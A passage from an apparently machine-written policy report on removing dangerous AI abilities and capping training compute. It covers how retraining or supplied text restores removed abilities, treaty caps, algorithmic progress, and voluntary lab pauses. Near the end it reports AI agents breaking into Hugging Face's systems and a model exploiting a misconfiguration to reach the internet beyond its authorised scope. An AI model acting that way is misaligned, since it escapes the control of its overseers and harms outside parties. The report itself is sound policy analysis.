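| Confining biology to reserved parameters | 92 million | 67% |

Restoring the ability after filtering or confinement took almost as much training as learning the subject from scratch, while restoring it after unlearning with RMU took far less. None of these removals is permanent, but the more durable ones are hard to reverse without a large collection of suitable text.

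The evidence for confinement comes from small models and harmless subjects, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They say their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. An earlier test in *Gradient Routing*, on a 28-million-parameter model, was less favourable to confinement. After retraining on 64 examples, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant, and confinement did no better than RMU once the researchers allowed for the general loss of performance that confinement caused.

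### Information supplied at run time

Even a durable removal affects only what is stored in the model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason, and the passages supplied the facts they lacked. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave broader protection, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied information. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model may regain a missing ability by searching online.

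A filtered model can still use the information missing from its training data if a search tool supplies it. How much this matters depends on how easy the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look it up directly, so the model may add little. A company that keeps its model's weights private could benefit by connecting a filtered model to a restricted database only for trusted biologists.

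## Limits on training and computing power

Limiting the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute, holds back its abilities in general, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. Developers who instead remove a particular ability have to know in advance which one is dangerous. Several groups want governments to agree on a limit on training compute, mainly to stop anyone from building a system far more capable than people.

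### Why regulators count operations

Engineers count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and can estimate it before training starts. By a common rule of thumb,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training the largest Llama-3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can report its planned compute before training begins, whereas a regulator who tests finished models may discover a dangerous ability only after it exists.

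*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is suited to regulation. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment that uses a lot of power, so inspectors can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. Computing operations can also be counted, whereas algorithms and skills are hard to quantify.

Parameters can be counted too, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that several researchers consider training compute easier to monitor. A parameter count also doesn't show how long the model trained. With 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens, or a 140-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion.

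Compute has also tracked performance fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α sets its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores gives every model a value of C, even if two models never took the same test. GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

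Among models built by the same method, C rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. At the average slope Ho and colleagues found, ten times the compute raises C by about 0.39, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. C is a single number, so it doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one involving images.

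### Thresholds that trigger duties

The best-known threshold in law, set by the European Union's AI Act, imposes duties on developers without limiting how large a model they may train. As Ansari describes the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 executive order in the United States also attached reporting duties to a compute threshold, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

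The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models cross the European threshold at which duties apply. Some researchers have recommended raising that threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Supporters of a cap on compute instead expect to lower the cap over time, because a fixed cap, like one on size, permits more capable models as methods improve.

### What the proposed caps would forbid

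Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty for a global cap on compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), when few such drafts existed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four later or revised proposals that give numbers, including one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Miotti. The last column gives the highest speed, in operations per second, at which each proposal would let a system run.

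| Proposal | Ban on training above | Reporting, approval or monitoring from | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 |

The strictest cap is a thousandth of the loosest. The Llama model above would be legal under only the two loosest of the four caps.

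*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP, more than any system had used at the time. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without affecting existing products. A separate speed limit of 10^20 operations a second would restrict test-time compute, which the training cap does not cover. That limit is still a thousand times the upper estimate that Trazzi and Yampolskiy used for a human brain.

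Aguirre wants chips to help enforce the limits. A chip could, for example, stop after a licensed number of operations and resume only when it received a new licence. He accepts that compute is a rough proxy for capability, and capability a rough proxy for risk. He thinks the cap would probably not prevent human-level systems capable of serious disruption unless it were quite low, so he also proposes strict legal liability and safety licensing for such systems.

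Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They therefore set the threshold for the ban below the amount of computation already used to train several existing models. For example, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another at that scale.

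Developers would need approval for training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement and could change its thresholds. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

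Developers could try to evade any of these caps by hiding training or moving it beyond regulators' reach, so all of the caps depend on inspection. Even if every developer complied, a cap would become less effective over time.

### How quickly better methods erode a cap

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the time until a capability fits under the cap is

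years = ln(requirement today / cap) / ln(yearly factor).

The table shows the result for capabilities that need ten or a hundred times the cap today.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Ten times the cap | A hundred times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took only four times the computing power that Scher and colleagues propose as a limit. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within that limit 15 months after its training. With a yearly fall by a factor of sixty, this would take four months.

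The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The range is wide because nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Leading developers have improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, so researchers have to work out how much each contributed.

Ho and colleagues do this by writing capability as

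C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compare models of different sizes built by the same method, which gives an average slope of 0.168 for three generations of Meta's Llama models. Then they subtract k × ln(F) from the capability of each leading model and see how fast the remainder, b, has grown. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

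e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Small differences in k have a large effect on the answer, because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models gave a slope of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. A lower slope means that extra compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and trust that result less, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. When statistical error is also included, their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

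The central estimate rises from sixfold to ninefold if the calculation follows the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. The calculation assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, an assumption Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. If methods improve faster for large models than for small ones, an average rate would be a poor guide to any particular cap.

A cap on training compute would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 a year with compute held constant. On those central estimates, freezing training compute would remove a little under half of the yearly progress. The real effect could be larger, because researchers need compute to find better methods.

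### Research under a cap

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested that last possibility on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

Many important ideas needed little computation. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 25,000th of the strictest proposed cap, on one machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, though some needed a large cluster for a short time. One of these was ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips.

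Barnett then imagined two severe limits on researchers. One capped their total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the other capped their hardware at eight H100 chips. Each would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

If all the innovations had contributed equally, losing half of them would have slowed the yearly fall in required compute from threefold to 1.7-fold, and a capability needing ten times the cap would have taken 4.2 years to fit under it instead of 2.1. But no government is considering a limit that severe. The caps in the table above are far higher than GPT-2's compute, and they apply to training a single model, not to everything a laboratory does.

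The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at full scale, so each discovery probably took more compute than estimated. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully and might have looked for different ideas. The study also omits post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. Among innovations whose compute could be measured, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress.

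Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap has to come with restrictions on research. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that capability will otherwise keep rising through better methods. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced compute requirements 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research, though it would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

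### Lowering the cap, and the value of delay

Supporters of caps reply that governments can lower them. Aguirre calls his numbers "adjustable", and Scher and colleagues would allow changes during negotiations and afterwards. To keep the permitted capability constant, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall after two years to about 1.1 × 10^23 at the threefold rate, or 2.8 × 10^20 at the sixtyfold rate. The lower figure is well below the level at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin. Since researchers can't agree on the rate, governments would not know how fast to lower the cap, and would have to choose between a wide safety margin and the risk of lowering it too slowly.

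A lower cap also affects many more people. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations but only two weeks to perform 10^22. Once 10^22 operations were enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough for such training, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

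Lowering a cap does nothing about models that already exist. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes only a few (Barnett 2026). A developer could also copy the finished weights easily, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A cap therefore has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Even under a lower cap, a developer can use an existing large model to train a capable small one through distillation, covered earlier.

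The paper examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. It describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a published method. Governments could also lose control through the spread of untracked chips, the release of a dangerous model, or economic dependence on AI. Barnett finds no clear sign that would show governments when it was too late. The recommended steps, such as tracking chips and keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places, would prepare for a cap without imposing one. Barnett and the group that drafted the agreement all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the agreement calls for a halt, so their papers are not independent assessments of that policy.

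A temporary cap could still be worthwhile. Aguirre argues that it would gain time, though he concedes that if requirements fell 2.5-fold a year, as one study found for image recognition, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". By the table's rough figures, a cap set at a tenth of the compute a dangerous capability needs would delay that capability by about two years at the slow rate and seven months at the fast one, if governments never changed the cap. Two years might be enough to build inspection systems or pass liability laws, but seven months probably would not be.

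### What companies have done voluntarily

No government has adopted caps like these, but companies have sometimes stopped their own training. A company that promises to stop can also withdraw that promise, much as an agent that can edit its own gate can remove the limit.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change therefore weakened the commitment when competition was close, which is when a company has the most reason to neglect safeguards.

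During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

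In September, another model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access during training. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. An earlier Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

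Anthropic's next pause, which did not follow an incident, delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model's conduct matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

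| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, announced in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Training and some other uses of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced |
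| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Use of each new leading model to build its successors | 14 days per model |
| Anthropic | Public release of new leading models | No end date announced |

These measures postponed work without limiting how much compute the companies could use afterwards. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't reduce what it can do inside the company. Anthropic's delay was only partial, since UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. If methods kept improving at the rates above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall in six weeks by about 12% at the threefold rate and 38% at the sixtyfold rate. The delayed model could then start from better methods and make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic also moved dozens of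 engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees, which could slow its progress for longer than the pause.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow algorithmic progress. It keeps a new model from immediately helping to design the next one, which could speed up the search for better methods. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors' demands. He has asked for federal legislation because he doubts that every company will adopt voluntary measures.

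OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by suggesting a flexible limit on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would not weaken as methods improve, but capability is much harder to measure than compute, especially before training has finished.
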